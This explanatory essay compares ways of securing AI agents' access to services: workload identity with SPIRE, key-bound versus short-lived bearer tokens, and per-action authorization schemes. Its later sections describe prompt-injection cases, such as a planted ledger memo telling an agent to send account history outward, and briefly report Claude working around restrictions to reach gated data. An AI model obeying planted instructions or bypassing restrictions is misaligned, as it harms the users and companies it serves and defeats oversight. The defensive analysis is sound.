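SPIRE replaces many stored secrets with trust in a few parts of the infrastructure. Amazon must identify the machine correctly, and the operating system must report the right process. The helper has the private keys of the programs it serves, so an attacker who takes it over can impersonate those programs. An attacker who controls the server's signing key can create any identity in the trust domain. Anyone who can change the registration entries can do the same by assigning B's name to another program.

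Using API keys already requires much of this trust, because an attacker who controls the operating system could read B's memory and steal the key. Trust in the server and the registration entries is the larger addition, because one fault there affects every agent in the company.

The first time the helper connects, it must also check that it has reached the real SPIRE server. It does this with a small file of the server's public certificates, which isn't secret but must be genuine. An administrator can turn the check off, but SPIFFE warns that someone intercepting the connection could then control the SPIRE infrastructure. Where no cloud platform can identify the machine, an administrator can install the helper with a one-time token. This brings back a stored first secret, although the token expires as soon as the helper uses it.

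The project's own engineers have criticised their standard setup on similar grounds. SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026) proposes testing any installation by checking whether anything underneath SPIRE needs a certificate that SPIRE didn't issue. The conventional way of running several SPIRE servers for reliability fails this test because it depends on another certificate issuer, which the company has to secure separately.

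Loose registration entries are a more common weakness. If B's entry requires only a certain user account on a certain machine, malware in another program running under that account also meets the requirement, so the helper gives it B's certificate. Unlike Shai-Hulud 2, this malware doesn't need to find a stored key, because it can request a new one. A stricter entry could also require a specific container image, but no entry can exclude B itself once it has been hijacked.

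### The cost of a five-minute credential

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agents, each with its own credential that lasts five minutes. Replacing each credential as it expires means issuing about 333 a second (100,000 / 300). SPIRE by default renews a certificate halfway through its life, so it would issue about 667 a second. With one-hour certificates, SPIRE's rate would fall to about 56 a second.

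The number of certificates can depend more on the number of machines than on the number of agents. SPIRE's helper prepares a certificate for each registration entry rather than each process. If 100 copies of B on one machine match the same entry, they all receive the same certificate and key. A company with 100,000 identical agents on 1,000 machines would then need 1,000 certificates, or about seven renewals a second at the five-minute setting. But R can't tell the 100 copies on a machine apart.

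These figures are averages. After an outage long enough for every certificate to expire, all 100,000 separately identified agents would need a new one at once. A server that could issue 667 certificates a second would take two and a half minutes to issue them all.

### When the issuer is down

If the SPIRE server fails, B can keep working until its current certificate expires. At the five-minute setting, that leaves between two and a half and five minutes, depending on when the helper last renewed the certificate. After that, R refuses new connections from B, and the report is left unfinished.

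New agents may have trouble sooner. A new copy of B can start if the helper on its machine already has a suitable certificate in memory; otherwise it has to wait. In Defakto's SPIFFE product, the helper doesn't pass a server error on to the program. According to Defakto's troubleshooting guide, the request for a certificate hangs until the helper succeeds or the program stops waiting. A developer may see an agent that seems frozen, with no message about identity. If the helper itself fails, no program on that machine can get a new credential, though *SPIRE High Availability*, a vendor's guide, says most running programs should continue until their credentials expire.

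An agent whose certificate has expired may also stay cut off for several minutes after the server returns. SPIRE's helper waits five seconds after its first failed contact with the server and longer after each further failure, up to four minutes. Administrators can lower the four-minute limit, but then more helpers will contact the server as soon as it comes back.

Running more servers helps limit the effect of an outage. SPIFFE's *Scaling SPIRE* describes a nested arrangement in which a top-level server authorises regional servers to sign certificates themselves, so they can continue if the top level goes down. But a regional failure still affects that region's agents, and each extra server is another place where an attacker might find a signing key.

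SPIRE also has a setting for surviving long outages, but its limits suggest that the designers had much longer lifetimes in mind. An administrator can ask for certificates with enough life left to cover an outage, but the minimum is 24 hours. SPIFFE requires at least 12 hours between issuing a certificate and renewing it, so the certificate has to last at least 36 hours. The setting doesn't apply to JWT-SVIDs. For each certificate, a company therefore has to choose between keeping the agent running through a day-long failure of the issuer and having stolen credentials expire in five minutes.

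For Alice's quarterly report, a one-hour certificate might be a sensible compromise. The certificate is bound to a key, so a copy in a log is harmless, and the company gets at least half an hour to repair the server. Five minutes makes more sense for a JWT-SVID, which is a bearer token, so anyone who copies it can use it until it expires.

### Is it one agent or a thousand?

The requirement that each agent have exactly one identifier doesn't define what counts as an agent. The company may run a thousand copies of B, all with the same model, instructions and tools. Salowey and colleagues distinguish a workload from a workload instance, which is one running copy. In their architecture, an identifier can name a workload, an instance or a whole service, and the organisation that issues the identifier chooses which.

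If all thousand copies share one name, R needs only one rule to let B read the ledgers. But a shared name has the drawbacks of a shared API key, since R can't tell the copies apart in its log or block just one. Separate names would fix that, but an administrator can't write a new rule for every copy when each runs for only three minutes.

*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) proposes a way to give each agent its own name without writing separate rules for each one. Carleton works at Anthropic, but the draft is personal and doesn't represent the company's plans. He considers platforms that host many agents for each customer, where the person who creates an agent usually isn't allowed to arrange its access to other services. In practice, nobody issues credentials for each agent, and the whole installation shares one credential.

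Under this proposal, the platform gives every agent a permanent identifier that it never reuses. When an agent needs access, the platform signs a short statement containing this identifier and some of the agent's properties, such as its group and role. The service's authorization server has approved the platform once, in advance, so it can accept agents that are new to it. The server then grants permissions based on the agent's properties. For example, it could let every agent in the finance group read ledgers and log which agent read them.

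This seems to me the best answer to the problem of identical copies, but it is far from finished, and many sections of the draft are placeholders. The signed statement is still a bearer credential, and Carleton lists binding it to a key as future work. R's log is also only as accurate as the platform's statements, because the platform decides which identifier and properties go into each one.

### One agent with two tasks

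A different problem arises when an agent does several jobs at once. Suppose one running copy of B is preparing two reports, one for Alice and one for Bob, who may see sales figures but not the ledgers. SPIRE gives that process a single identity. R needs to determine which report each request belongs to, but it can't do so from B's name or certificate.

Kasselman and colleagues leave that job to the authorisation layer. B would have one access token that names Alice and another that names Bob, and R would have to check both the agent and the person before answering. This is sound on R's side, but both tokens are available to the same process, and R has to rely on B to attach the right one. If a bug or a planted instruction in Bob's task leads B to use Alice's token, R will receive what looks like a correct request from B on Alice's authority.

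The company could avoid this by starting a separate copy of B for each task, with its own container and token. This uses more computing and requires issuing more tokens, but a mistake in Bob's report can no longer reach Alice's token. The company must also decide which permissions each task needs. The draft calls the task a "mission", notes that people usually describe it in ordinary language, and treats translating that description into permissions as out of scope.

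Identity becomes even less clear when agents create other agents. At the July meeting, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that use the credentials of the agent that started them, so every request appears to come from the parent. According to the IETF minutes, another participant objected, asking how agents could share a credential that requires proof of a private key. They can if they run in the same process or if the parent signs for them. Binding a credential to a key stops outsiders from using it, but doesn't distinguish between two agents that can both use the key.

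### Agents that don't look like workloads

Several people at the July meeting doubted the draft's basic premise. One said that not all agents are workloads, and asked whether a program with only a client name and a password would count as one. Another withheld support because the draft mixed up definitions. At the June meeting, Yaron Sheffer supported the project but thought the text read like a "shopping list of standards". He wanted the draft to explain whether the WIMSE credentials were enough on their own or always needed OAuth as well.

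The table of layers partly answers Sheffer. A WIMSE credential is enough for R to recognise B when B acts for itself under rules that R already has. When B needs Alice's authority, something else has to carry it, and this draft uses OAuth. Salowey and colleagues also require agents to keep actions taken for a person clearly distinct from those they take independently, and suggest separate workload identities or token scopes. Kasselman and colleagues allow each agent only one identifier, so an agent that does both would have to use separate scopes.

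NIST's position in its August post is close to that of Kasselman and colleagues. The argument for combining standards depends on how well they work together in a real company, which a set of documents can't show. The demonstration project that Booth and colleagues proposed would therefore be a useful test.

The hardest case for the workload model may be a coding agent on Alice's own laptop. In a data centre, the company chooses the machine, the container and the service account, so all three help identify the program. On the laptop, the agent usually runs under Alice's account, as do her browser and email program, so checking the user account can't distinguish them. The draft's authors suggested at the June meeting that device-management software could supply some of the evidence, since it can report that the laptop is up to date and belongs to the company. To give the agent an identity separate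 from Alice's, the company would also have to run it in a container or under its own account, and keep her existing keys and tokens out of its reach.

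## The second view: signed requests in place of bearer tokens

Agent B can have a certificate that expires within the hour and still send R an access token that works for anyone who copies it. The two remedies are to make the token expire sooner and to bind it to B's private key.

### Impossible or merely tedious

In May 2026, Anthropic published a guide for companies that run agents, which sorts security measures into three tiers and treats short-lived tokens as the minimum. The announcement, Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), lists the tiers as Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. But the guide itself, as quoted in Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), lists them as Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, so "Advanced" can mean either the middle or the top tier. Commentators mostly use the guide's names.

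| Tier | Intended for | How an agent proves its identity |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Small teams and early deployments | Cryptographic identity and short-lived tokens |
| Enterprise | Most organisations | Certificates and mutual TLS |
| Advanced | Regulated or high-stakes work | Keys held in hardware, with evidence about the machine's state |

Static API keys don't meet even the bottom tier's requirements. Anthropic tells companies that replace such keys on a schedule to treat the keys as a known gap.

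The guide also offers a test for any security measure: whether it makes an attack impossible or just tedious. Anthropic reasons that an attacker who uses AI has unlimited patience and pays almost nothing per attempt, so measures that only slow the attacker down, such as rate limits, unusual port numbers and codes sent by text message, lose much of their value. Howard (2026), in *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, calls the test the most useful thing in the guide but isn't sure about the premise. Howard's own experiments with a coding agent keep running into usage limits, and attackers have to pay for their models too.

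In June, Dick Hardt applied the test to the guide itself. Hardt edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, co-wrote the standard for bearer tokens, and now runs the identity company Hellō. In *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test*, Hardt (2026) argues that a short-lived bearer token fails the test because it can still be stolen, even though the thief has less time to use it. He would have the agent sign its requests with a private key that never leaves the agent. He has an interest in the answer, since he is developing a protocol that works this way.

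Anthropic doesn't seem to share this verdict. According to jc-aiwiki's *Zero Trust for AI Agents*, a set of notes on the guide, Anthropic includes expiring tokens among the measures that pass. Hardt's summary of the same passage leaves them out.

They can reach opposite conclusions about short token lifetimes because the protection depends on the attack. A contractor who finds a token in yesterday's log can't use it if it expired after five minutes. But malware that copies the token as B sends it can still use it if it acts before the token expires.

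Hardt also objects that the guide doesn't mention bound tokens at any tier. The guide's Enterprise tier does make agents prove, through mutual TLS, that they hold a private key. But that proof covers only the connection, and a token sent over it is still a bearer token unless something ties it to the connection.

### Tying a token to a certificate

Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, supply that tie:

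1. B connects to the authorization server by mutual TLS.
2. The server computes a digest of B's certificate and writes it into the access token, in a field named `cnf` (for "confirmation").
3. B connects to R with the same certificate and sends the token.
4. R computes the digest of the certificate it has just received and compares it with the one in the token. If they differ, R refuses the request.

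A contractor who copies this token can connect with his own certificate, but its digest won't match. R doesn't need to know who issued B's certificate, which could even be self-signed, because it is used here only to prove that B holds the key.

Renewal is less convenient. The digest covers the whole certificate, so a new certificate invalidates every token tied to the old one. SPIRE replaces a one-hour certificate after about half an hour, and B then needs a new token for each service it uses. With five-minute certificates, B would need new tokens every two and a half minutes.

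Proxies that hide B's certificate from R cause more trouble. A proxy can pass on the certificate's details, but Campbell and colleagues don't specify how, and R has to trust what the proxy sends.

### DPoP

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) puts the proof in the request itself. In the standard by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, B creates a key pair and proves possession of it when asking for a token. The authorization server ties the token to B's public key. For each request, B then signs a small JWT, called the proof, and sends it along with the token. The proof has these main fields:

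| Field | Content | What R checks |
|---|---|---|
| `jwk` | B's public key | It verifies the signature and is the key tied to the token |
| `htm` | The HTTP method, such as GET or POST | It matches the request |
| `htu` | The address, without anything after a question mark | It matches the request |
| `iat` | The time of signing | It is recent |
| `jti` | A random identifier | R hasn't seen it before, if R keeps a record |
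| `ath` | A digest of the access token | It matches the token in the request |
| `nonce` | A value that R supplied earlier | It matches, if R supplied one |

The proof doesn't cover the request's body, most of its headers, or its query string, such as the quarter=3 in ledger.example/entries?quarter=3. This gap matters more for MCP, where a server typically receives all tool calls as POST requests to one address, with the tool's name and inputs in the body. A proof that B signed for reading a ledger would also match a call that changes one.

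Fett and colleagues left these parts out because software along the way often reformats HTTP messages, which can break a signature over the whole message. They rely on TLS to protect the unsigned parts. An attacker would therefore have to get the proof where TLS ends, such as from a gateway's log, and use it before it becomes too old. The standard suggests a limit of seconds or minutes.

R can stop this replay by recording each `jti` and refusing to accept it twice. That is easy on one server but harder when a dozen servers share the address, because they all need to access the same record.

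### Signing more of the request

*HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) lets the sender choose which parts of a message to sign, so the signature can stay valid when software along the way changes other parts. B lists the signed parts in one header and puts the signature in another. The list might include the method, the full address and the access token. To cover the body, B adds a header with a digest of the body and signs that header. R rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature, then checks the digest against the body.

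Letting the signer choose which parts of a request to sign is also a risk. A signature that covers only the date is valid but protects almost nothing, so R must require signatures to cover a minimum list of parts.

| Method | Where the proof is | What it covers | Effect of a proxy that ends TLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate-bound token | The TLS connection | Everything sent on that connection | R depends on the proxy for B's certificate |
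| DPoP | A header | Method, address without the query, and token | Works if R knows the address that B used |
| HTTP Message Signatures | Two headers | Whatever B lists, including the body | Works if the proxy leaves those parts alone |

None of the three limits what B may do. Hardt also criticises the guide on this point, for treating permission as access to a tool rather than approval of a particular call. A signature over the body proves which ledger B asked for, but R still has to decide whether B should get it.

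### AAuth

A signature is only useful if R knows whose key made it. Hardt's protocol, AAuth, lets R find out, even if R has never dealt with the agent before. The latest version, Hardt (2026), *AAuth Protocol*, is dated 25 September and is more than 160 pages long. It is a personal draft, unlike the IETF standards it builds on and the workload draft that the WIMSE group has adopted.

Each running copy of an agent gets its own identifier and signing key, which avoids the shared identity that SPIRE can give to copies on the same machine. A server called the agent provider issues B an agent token that ties B's identifier to its public key. The provider also publishes the keys that others need to check such tokens. B signs every request with HTTP Message Signatures. In the simplest arrangement, R verifies the agent token and the signature, then applies its own rules about that agent.

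That isn't enough for Alice's report, because R also needs to know about Alice. For this, the July version of Hardt's *AAuth Protocol* describes a person server, which Alice chooses and which represents her:

1. B sends R a signed request with its agent token, which includes the address of Alice's person server.
2. R returns a resource token, which describes the access that B needs.
3. B sends the resource token to the person server, which gets Alice's consent and returns an auth token with facts about her and the approved scope.
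4. B signs its request for the ledger and includes the auth token. R checks both and applies its own policy.

Anyone who copied the tokens in these steps would still need B's private key to use them. The September version has five such arrangements, up from four in July. They range from one with only the agent and the service to one in which the service has its own authorization server.

Hardt's ambitions for the protocol seem to have grown. An April version of *AAuth Protocol* (2026) described the protocol as a complement to OAuth and called bearer tokens the right choice where they already work well. The September version has a section titled "Drop-In Replacement for API Keys and OAuth".

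### The Agent Authenticator

If B keeps its private key in an ordinary file, malware can copy the key as easily as a token. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, a design from November 2026, therefore keeps keys in a security chip or another protected part of the processor. It borrows from passkeys, which people use instead of passwords. A passkey is a key pair for one website, and the browser, not the user, identifies the site, which protects users who mistake a fake site for the real one.

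Ganesan gives a similar role to the harness. A separate program, the authenticator, holds a different key for each agent and service. When B wants to call R, the harness reads R's name from the live connection and passes it to the authenticator. The model can ask for an action, but it can't choose which service the signature is for. If a planted instruction sends B to an attacker's server, the authenticator has no key for that server.

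Before B can use a key, Alice must sign a mandate with her own passkey. The mandate lists the services and actions she allows, the actions that need her fresh approval, and an expiry date. For each login, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs a record that contains:

- R's name and a one-time challenge from R
- a digest of the mandate
- the action that B has asked for
- a counter that must increase every time, so that R can detect a cloned key
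- a grade from 0 to 3 for how well the hardware protects the key
- whether Alice approved this particular action

If the action needs approval, Alice gets a summary on her phone and signs it there. R checks everything, then issues a short-lived access token bound with DPoP. So Ganesan's design uses both remedies.

Nobody has tested the design, and Ganesan hasn't built a full version and reports no measurements. He judges from published accounts of five real incidents that it would have blocked three and contained two. One of the three is the 2025 Nx attack, in which malicious packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Ganesan argues that the malware would have found nothing to copy if the keys had been in hardware. His argument assumes that every service those developers used had adopted the scheme.

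Binding also accounts for only part of the predicted benefit. Against the malicious GitHub bug report, Ganesan relies on a mandate limited to certain repositories. Against the Shai-Hulud worm, he relies partly on a person approving every package before publication. A company could introduce either measure while keeping bearer tokens, and approval works only if people read what they approve.

### What a stolen token is worth

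Suppose a thief copies one of B's access tokens at a random moment, starts using it immediately and sends five requests a second. On average, half the token's lifetime remains, so a one-hour token allows 5 × 1,800 = 9,000 requests and a five-minute token allows 5 × 150 = 750. If the token is bound to a key, the thief also needs that key to make any of these requests.

This assumes that R accepts the token until it expires, with no limit on requests, that nobody notices the theft and revokes the token, and that the thief steals only one token. A thief who can keep reading B's log can steal each new token and send 18,000 requests an hour, however short the tokens' lifetime is. If the log also contains B's refresh token, and that token isn't bound, the thief can get new access tokens without reading the log again.

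The figure of zero for bound tokens assumes that R checks the binding on every request. With DPoP, it also assumes that the thief can't reuse a proof. If R accepts proofs for a minute and doesn't record them, a thief who copies a proof and its token at a random point in that minute can send 150 requests on average, all with the same method and address.

A delay reduces the number of requests a thief can make much more for short-lived bearer tokens than for long-lived ones. If the thief needs two minutes to find the token and start using it, the average number of requests for a five-minute token falls from 750 to 270, because many tokens have expired by then. For a one-hour token, it falls only from 9,000 to about 8,400. After five minutes, every five-minute token has expired, while a one-hour token still allows about 7,600 requests on average.

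But if one request returns the whole ledger, a thief who can make 750 requests can do as much harm as one who can make 9,000. To bring the average below one request at this rate, the token would have to expire in less than 0.4 seconds, which isn't practical. Hardt's criticism holds on this point, since a shorter lifetime can't stop a thief who is fast enough and needs only one request.

### An attacker on B's machine

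Hardt writes that a compromised host yields no reusable credential if the key can't leave it. That is true once the attacker loses access to the host, but until then he can use the key to sign whatever he wants without copying it. Fett and colleagues write that with DPoP, an attacker who can run code inside the client can create new proofs for as long as the client is online, and can send them from another computer.

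He can also sign proofs in advance to use after he leaves. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who signs proofs with future dates on a work computer and takes them home. The proofs work until the access token expires. R can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that R supplies, since nobody can sign a value before knowing it. The first such value requires an extra exchange of messages, but R can include later ones in its normal replies.

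The table gives the average number of requests at five a second, for bearer tokens and for a bound token whose key is in hardware. It assumes that R supplies these values and refuses reused proofs.

| Situation | One-hour bearer token | Five-minute bearer token | Bound token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief copies one token and uses it at once | 9,000 | 750 | 0 |
| Thief copies one token and waits five minutes | about 7,600 | 0 | 0 |
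| Attacker controls B's machine for an hour | 18,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| The same attacker, after removal, with the last token he copied | 9,000 | 750 | 0 |

If the key is stored in a file, an attacker on the machine can copy it too and keep signing requests until someone revokes the key or the tokens tied to it. In that case, the advantage in the last row disappears.

Hardware doesn't fully protect against malware elsewhere on the same computer either. Ganesan's authenticator is supposed to sign only for agents that it started, but most desktop operating systems can't prove which program made a request. A hijacked agent also signs the attacker's requests, even if there is no malware on the computer.

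### The case for short-lived bearer tokens

Bearer tokens work almost everywhere, and Ganesan notes that OAuth 2.1 and MCP use them by default. To bind a token, the company has to change the agent, the authorization server and R, and a mistake in R can cancel the benefit. If R ignores the `cnf` field, it will accept the bound token from anyone, as it would a bearer token. Many MCP servers still use static keys or no credentials, so a five-minute bearer token would be a large improvement that needs no new protocol.

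Intermediaries are another argument for bearer tokens. A gateway that rewrites addresses passes a bearer token through unchanged, but the new address may cause a DPoP proof to fail its check. When B reaches R through an MCP server, B's signature protects only the call to that server, not the credential the server uses for R.

Managing the keys also takes work. A company must decide where to keep each key, what happens when an agent moves to another machine, and how a container that runs for ten seconds gets access to a security chip. DPoP reduces this work because B can create a key when it starts and discard it when it stops, so nobody has to distribute the key or back it up. Companies that use SPIRE already issue keys to their agents.

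The most interesting defence is that making attacks more tedious is worthwhile. Howard's point about budgets supports this, since an attacker who has to stay connected and use each token within minutes can't collect thousands and sell them later. The secrets that GitGuardian found still working after four years would all have been harmless if they had expired in an hour. But this defence relies on attackers being slow, and Anthropic mainly argues in the guide that AI is making them faster. An automated program could use a stolen token within a second.

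Anthropic and Hardt disagree mostly about where a company should start, since Anthropic puts hardware-held keys in its top tier and expects each tier's measures to move to lower tiers over time. For Alice's report, binding seems worth the effort. B already has a key and a certificate from SPIRE, and the company runs both the authorization server and R, so it can use certificate-bound tokens, or DPoP if a proxy is in the way. For an outside service that accepts only bearer tokens, a five-minute lifetime is the sensible choice.

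### What data would settle it

Binding adds protection over five-minute tokens only when a thief has the token but doesn't control B's machine, and uses the token within five minutes. The short lifetime already stops slower thieves, and binding doesn't stop an attacker who controls the machine. Suppose that out of 100 thefts, the attacker controlled the machine in 50 and waited more than five minutes in 30 of the others. Binding would then prevent 20 thefts that short lifetimes would not. These figures are invented, and there seem to be no public ones. Even the Drift theft is hard to classify, because the public accounts don't show whether the intruders could have used a private key kept in Drift's cloud environment.

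Investigators could supply real figures by reporting, for each theft, where the attacker found the token, whether he could also use the agent's key, how soon he first used the token, and what he had taken by the time it expired. A large cloud provider could also randomly assign half of its new agent accounts to require bound tokens and give the rest five-minute bearer tokens. It would need to count both thefts and legitimate requests that failed because of a proxy, a wrong clock or a lost key, since developers will turn binding off if it breaks enough legitimate requests.

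## The third view: a separate decision for every action

Short-lived certificates, bound tokens and signed requests don't stop a hijacked agent. If an attacker plants a memo in a ledger instructing agent B to send the full account history to an outside address, and B obeys, B still passes every identity check.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, treat this as the main danger of running AI agents on supercomputers. Like Hardt, Agentic Mesh's June 2026 article *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents* objects that a company following Anthropic's guide still has to decide whether a particular action belongs to the current task.

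Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, puts the argument in a form that can be tested. For each request, he records two facts as 1 or 0:

harm = (the request is outside the task) × (the service carries it out)

Training a model to resist planted instructions makes the first factor less likely to be 1. Checking each action against the task addresses the second, while proof of identity changes neither. Unintended actions don't always require an attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around restrictions on its own, for instance to reach data behind a token or a fee.

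### A ceiling for each task

The Agent Access Model, which Silverlock published for Cloudflare in August 2026, is the most detailed design built on this argument. Permission for one action doesn't carry over to the next. Each decision depends on which agent is asking, what task it is doing, and which protected data the task has already accessed.

Every task has a capability ceiling, a list of everything the agent may do before the task ends. Someone writes a template for each kind of task. The template for a quarterly report, for example, might allow reading certain ledgers and posting to the finance channel. When Alice asks for a report, the system keeps only the permissions that the template allows and that Alice and B both hold. If the template covers ledgers 1 to 4, Alice may open 1 to 3, and B may open 2 to 5, the ceiling contains ledgers 2 and 3. The ledgers' owner can restrict the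 ceiling further. B can ask for less than the ceiling but never for more. The company needs only one template for each kind of task, however many times the task runs.

An identity broker then issues a credential bound to a key that the harness holds. The credential names the agent, the person and the task, and expires no later than the task does.

The harness and the network both enforce the policy from outside the model. The harness checks every tool call, and can inspect the inputs and distinguish calls that only read from calls that make changes. The network blocks connections to destinations that aren't on the list, including connections from a program that B started without using a tool. Silverlock wants the two to fail independently, so that a bug in the harness doesn't also open the network. But they share the task policy, so a mistake in it affects both. The network check is also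 less precise, because it can often identify only the destination of an encrypted connection.

### Freezing the request

Checking an action is useless if the harness then carries out a different one. Suppose the harness checks whether B may read ledger 2, receives approval, and then builds the request from values that another part of the program can still change. The request might reach R naming ledger 7 instead. B's DPoP proof wouldn't expose the change, because it doesn't cover the request body.

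Silverlock therefore has the harness first assemble the complete request, including the operation, the resource, the recipient and any inputs that affect what the request can reach. The harness then freezes the request, submits it for a decision, and sends exactly the same version to R.

### Permissions that only shrink

A ceiling alone would leave B with all its permissions until the task ends, even after it has read something confidential. Silverlock adds what he calls the Trust Ratchet, which makes the task's history a kind of session state that can only take permissions away. The policy lists protected events, such as reading a ledger, and the permissions each one removes.

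When R returns the ledger, the harness withholds the data from B until every enforcement point has confirmed the new restrictions. Meanwhile, old work stops or finishes, and the network closes or rechecks open connections. So by the time B can read a planted instruction, it has already lost the permissions that the instruction might exploit.

Nobody can restore those permissions during the task, even by approving a request. Work that needs them has to start as a new task, and if that task receives protected data, it starts with the restrictions in place. This is inconvenient when an agent needs both a ledger and an exchange rate from an outside website, because someone has to arrange the steps so that the agent gets the rate before it reads the ledger.

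### The nightly reconciliation

Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's records with a company's own ledgers every night:

1. **Dispatch.** The scheduler starts the task with a ten-minute ceiling. The agent may fetch the processor's settlement report, read two ledgers, open a support case with the vendor, and post one summary to the finance channel.

2. **Protected data.** The agent fetches the report, which the policy classes as protected. The harness holds the report back and removes access to the processor and its support desk. Only the two ledger reads and the summary remain. The agent then receives the report and reads the ledgers.

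3. **Attack.** A memo in one ledger tells the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, and the harness refuses. If the agent tries to connect to the same destination directly, the network refuses as well.

4. **Output.** The agent can't write a message to the finance channel. A separate program stores the result in a fixed format, which has room for a status and some totals but no free text. The agent can only tell the channel tool which stored result to post.

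An ordinary list of permitted tools would not have blocked the third step, because opening a support case was a legitimate part of the task. The shrinking permissions stop the attack even if the model doesn't detect it.

Silverlock acknowledges that data could still leak through a compromised destination that remains on the list, an output format that is too permissive, or a route that avoids both checks. Alice's report is harder to protect than the reconciliation because it probably needs written commentary, which can contain anything B has read. The company would therefore have to rely mostly on controlling who receives the report. The example only illustrates a design, and Silverlock gives no measurements from a working system.

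### Google's reasoning engine

Valente and Zalewski also want a decision for every action on every resource, but their Beyond Zero model involves more analysis for each one. Fixed policies set a minimum level of security. Above that minimum, an AI system considers the person's job, how sensitive the data is, and what the person and the agent have been doing. It gets this information from personnel and project records, access logs, and the agent's own prompts, plans and tool calls. Much of the reasoning has to happen in advance, because using a model to reason about each request would slow everyone down. For example, an AI system might label a document "highly confidential" overnight so that a simple rule can use the label the next day.

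The engine can allow, deny or challenge a request. A challenge might require the user to explain the request, touch a security key or get a manager's approval. For more serious risks, a "containment" removes some or all of the user's access, and sometimes only the security team can lift it.

Google's example is an internal agent called SalesGenie, which is allowed to read sales reports but tries to open a strategic planning document. The agent and its user both have valid certificates, so BeyondCorp lets the request through. Beyond Zero finds that the user works on financial services accounts in the Northeast, has recently tried to open other unrelated data, and has no work assignment that matches the document. The user must confirm that the agent's request was intended, then get permission from the team that owns the data. After the user fails these challenges and a slower review of recent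 activity finishes, the system contains the user.

The first decision in this example rests on a fixed rule that highly confidential data requires a matching work assignment. AI mostly supplied the labels. This partly answers a common criticism, which appears in InfoQ's September report on the paper by Valente and Zalewski, that access control shouldn't depend on a system that can give different answers to the same question. The rule gives the same answer every time, but if the AI has mislabeled a document, that answer will be wrong every time. The slower review doesn't rest on a fixed rule.

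Silverlock raises a different objection, that an attacker who can plant text in what an agent reads can also influence the agent's apparent intentions. If B concludes from the memo that an audit requires the account history, B's plan will include a plausible reason for sending it, and the reasoning engine may read that plan. Silverlock would give the agent fewer abilities so that there is less to judge, though he thinks the two designs can work together.

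Some evidence suggests that they would catch different attacks. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) used simulated office sessions to compare checking actions against the current task with checking them against statistical models of each user's normal behaviour. With the alarm threshold set to flag 5% of legitimate actions, the task check caught 76% of a hijacked agent's malicious calls, and the behavioural models caught 7% to 12%. When a different person took over the account, the task check did no better than chance, because the intruder's requests became the new task. The best behavioural model caught 24% of the intruder's actions. The behavioural models were much simpler than what Google describes, so the test is weak evidence of how well Beyond Zero itself would do.

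Google hasn't published figures, but Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) say in *Going Beyond Zero* that early internal prototypes and deployments are improving the detection of access abuse. Kane Narraway, a security manager at Canva quoted by InfoQ, likes the goals but calls the paper aspirational because Google hasn't built all the parts. He also doubts that ordinary companies can copy it soon. Few have personnel and project records good enough for a machine to determine what each employee should be working on.

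### Granting one payment instead of the payment tool

Suppose Alice asks B to pay Acme's invoice 123, which is for €4,800 and due on Friday. A typical OAuth scope would let B make payments. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that even a perfectly specific task then leads to a broad grant, because the scope names an operation and leaves out the values that go into it. A narrower grant fixes some of those values:

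| What the grant allows | What a hijacked B could still do |
|---|---|
| Make payments | Pay anyone any amount |
| Pay Acme | Pay Acme too much |
| Pay Acme €4,800 for invoice 123 by Friday | Pay the invoice twice |
| The same payment, once only | Pay at an inconvenient time before Friday |

The last row requires the service to record that it has already made the payment. Agentic Mesh proposes grants of this kind that last a few minutes. A separate program holds the real access to the payment system, checks the grant and the inputs, and makes the payment itself.

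Alice may not know the values when she makes the request. If she asks B to pay "whatever we owe Acme", B has to look up the amount, and a planted email could supply a false one. *Beyond OAuth* proposes PAuth, a system that derives the limits from the wording of the task. According to Hagverdiyev, PAuth also checks where each value came from.

According to Hagverdiyev's summary of the PAuth tests, the results depended heavily on how the tasks were worded. After the researchers rewrote 100 tasks to be more precise, PAuth authorised all of them without asking the user. With the original wording, it authorised 71 without asking and needed a person's approval for the other 29. All 634 of the attackers' calls also led to a request for approval, so a careless user could still have let them through.

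In addition to limits on inputs, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends checking whether the current step needs a tool at all and restricting which tools the agent can see, how much data comes back to the model, and what a sub-agent receives. For Alice's report, the limit on returned data may matter most. If R returns only quarterly totals, B never receives individual transactions and so can't leak them.

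### The same hijacked request under four checks

Hagverdiyev tested checks on individual actions with 128 invented scenarios about files, calendars, mail and payments. In each one, a model working on a legitimate task came across a planted instruction to do something else. He ran five small models, with three to eight billion parameters, ten times on each scenario. After the model had chosen its next request, he sent that same request to four versions of the service, so any difference in the outcome came from the service's check.

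| Service's check | Harmful requests carried out |
|---|---|
| Valid signed token, no limit on actions | 1,649 |
| Token limited to the task's actions and resources | 0 |
| The same limits, with the token bound by DPoP | 0 |
| The same limits, checked by a separate policy program | 0 |

The models made 6,374 valid choices after seeing the planted text, and 2,054 of these were outside the task. Some of the 2,054 failed even with the unrestricted token, for reasons unrelated to security.

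A correctly working check should let zero harmful requests through here, because Hagverdiyev wrote down by hand what each task required and the attacks involved actions or resources outside those limits. He says himself that the zero isn't the interesting result. Binding the token with DPoP could add no protection, since the limits had already stopped every harmful request and a hijacked agent can sign its own requests.

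The checks also refused none of the 2,463 tool requests that the tasks permitted. That is encouraging, but it again depends on a researcher having written permissions that fitted each task exactly, and a company won't have a researcher to do this. Hagverdiyev recorded whether the agent continued safely after a refusal but not whether it gave the user a correct answer, so the test shows little about the quality of finished work.

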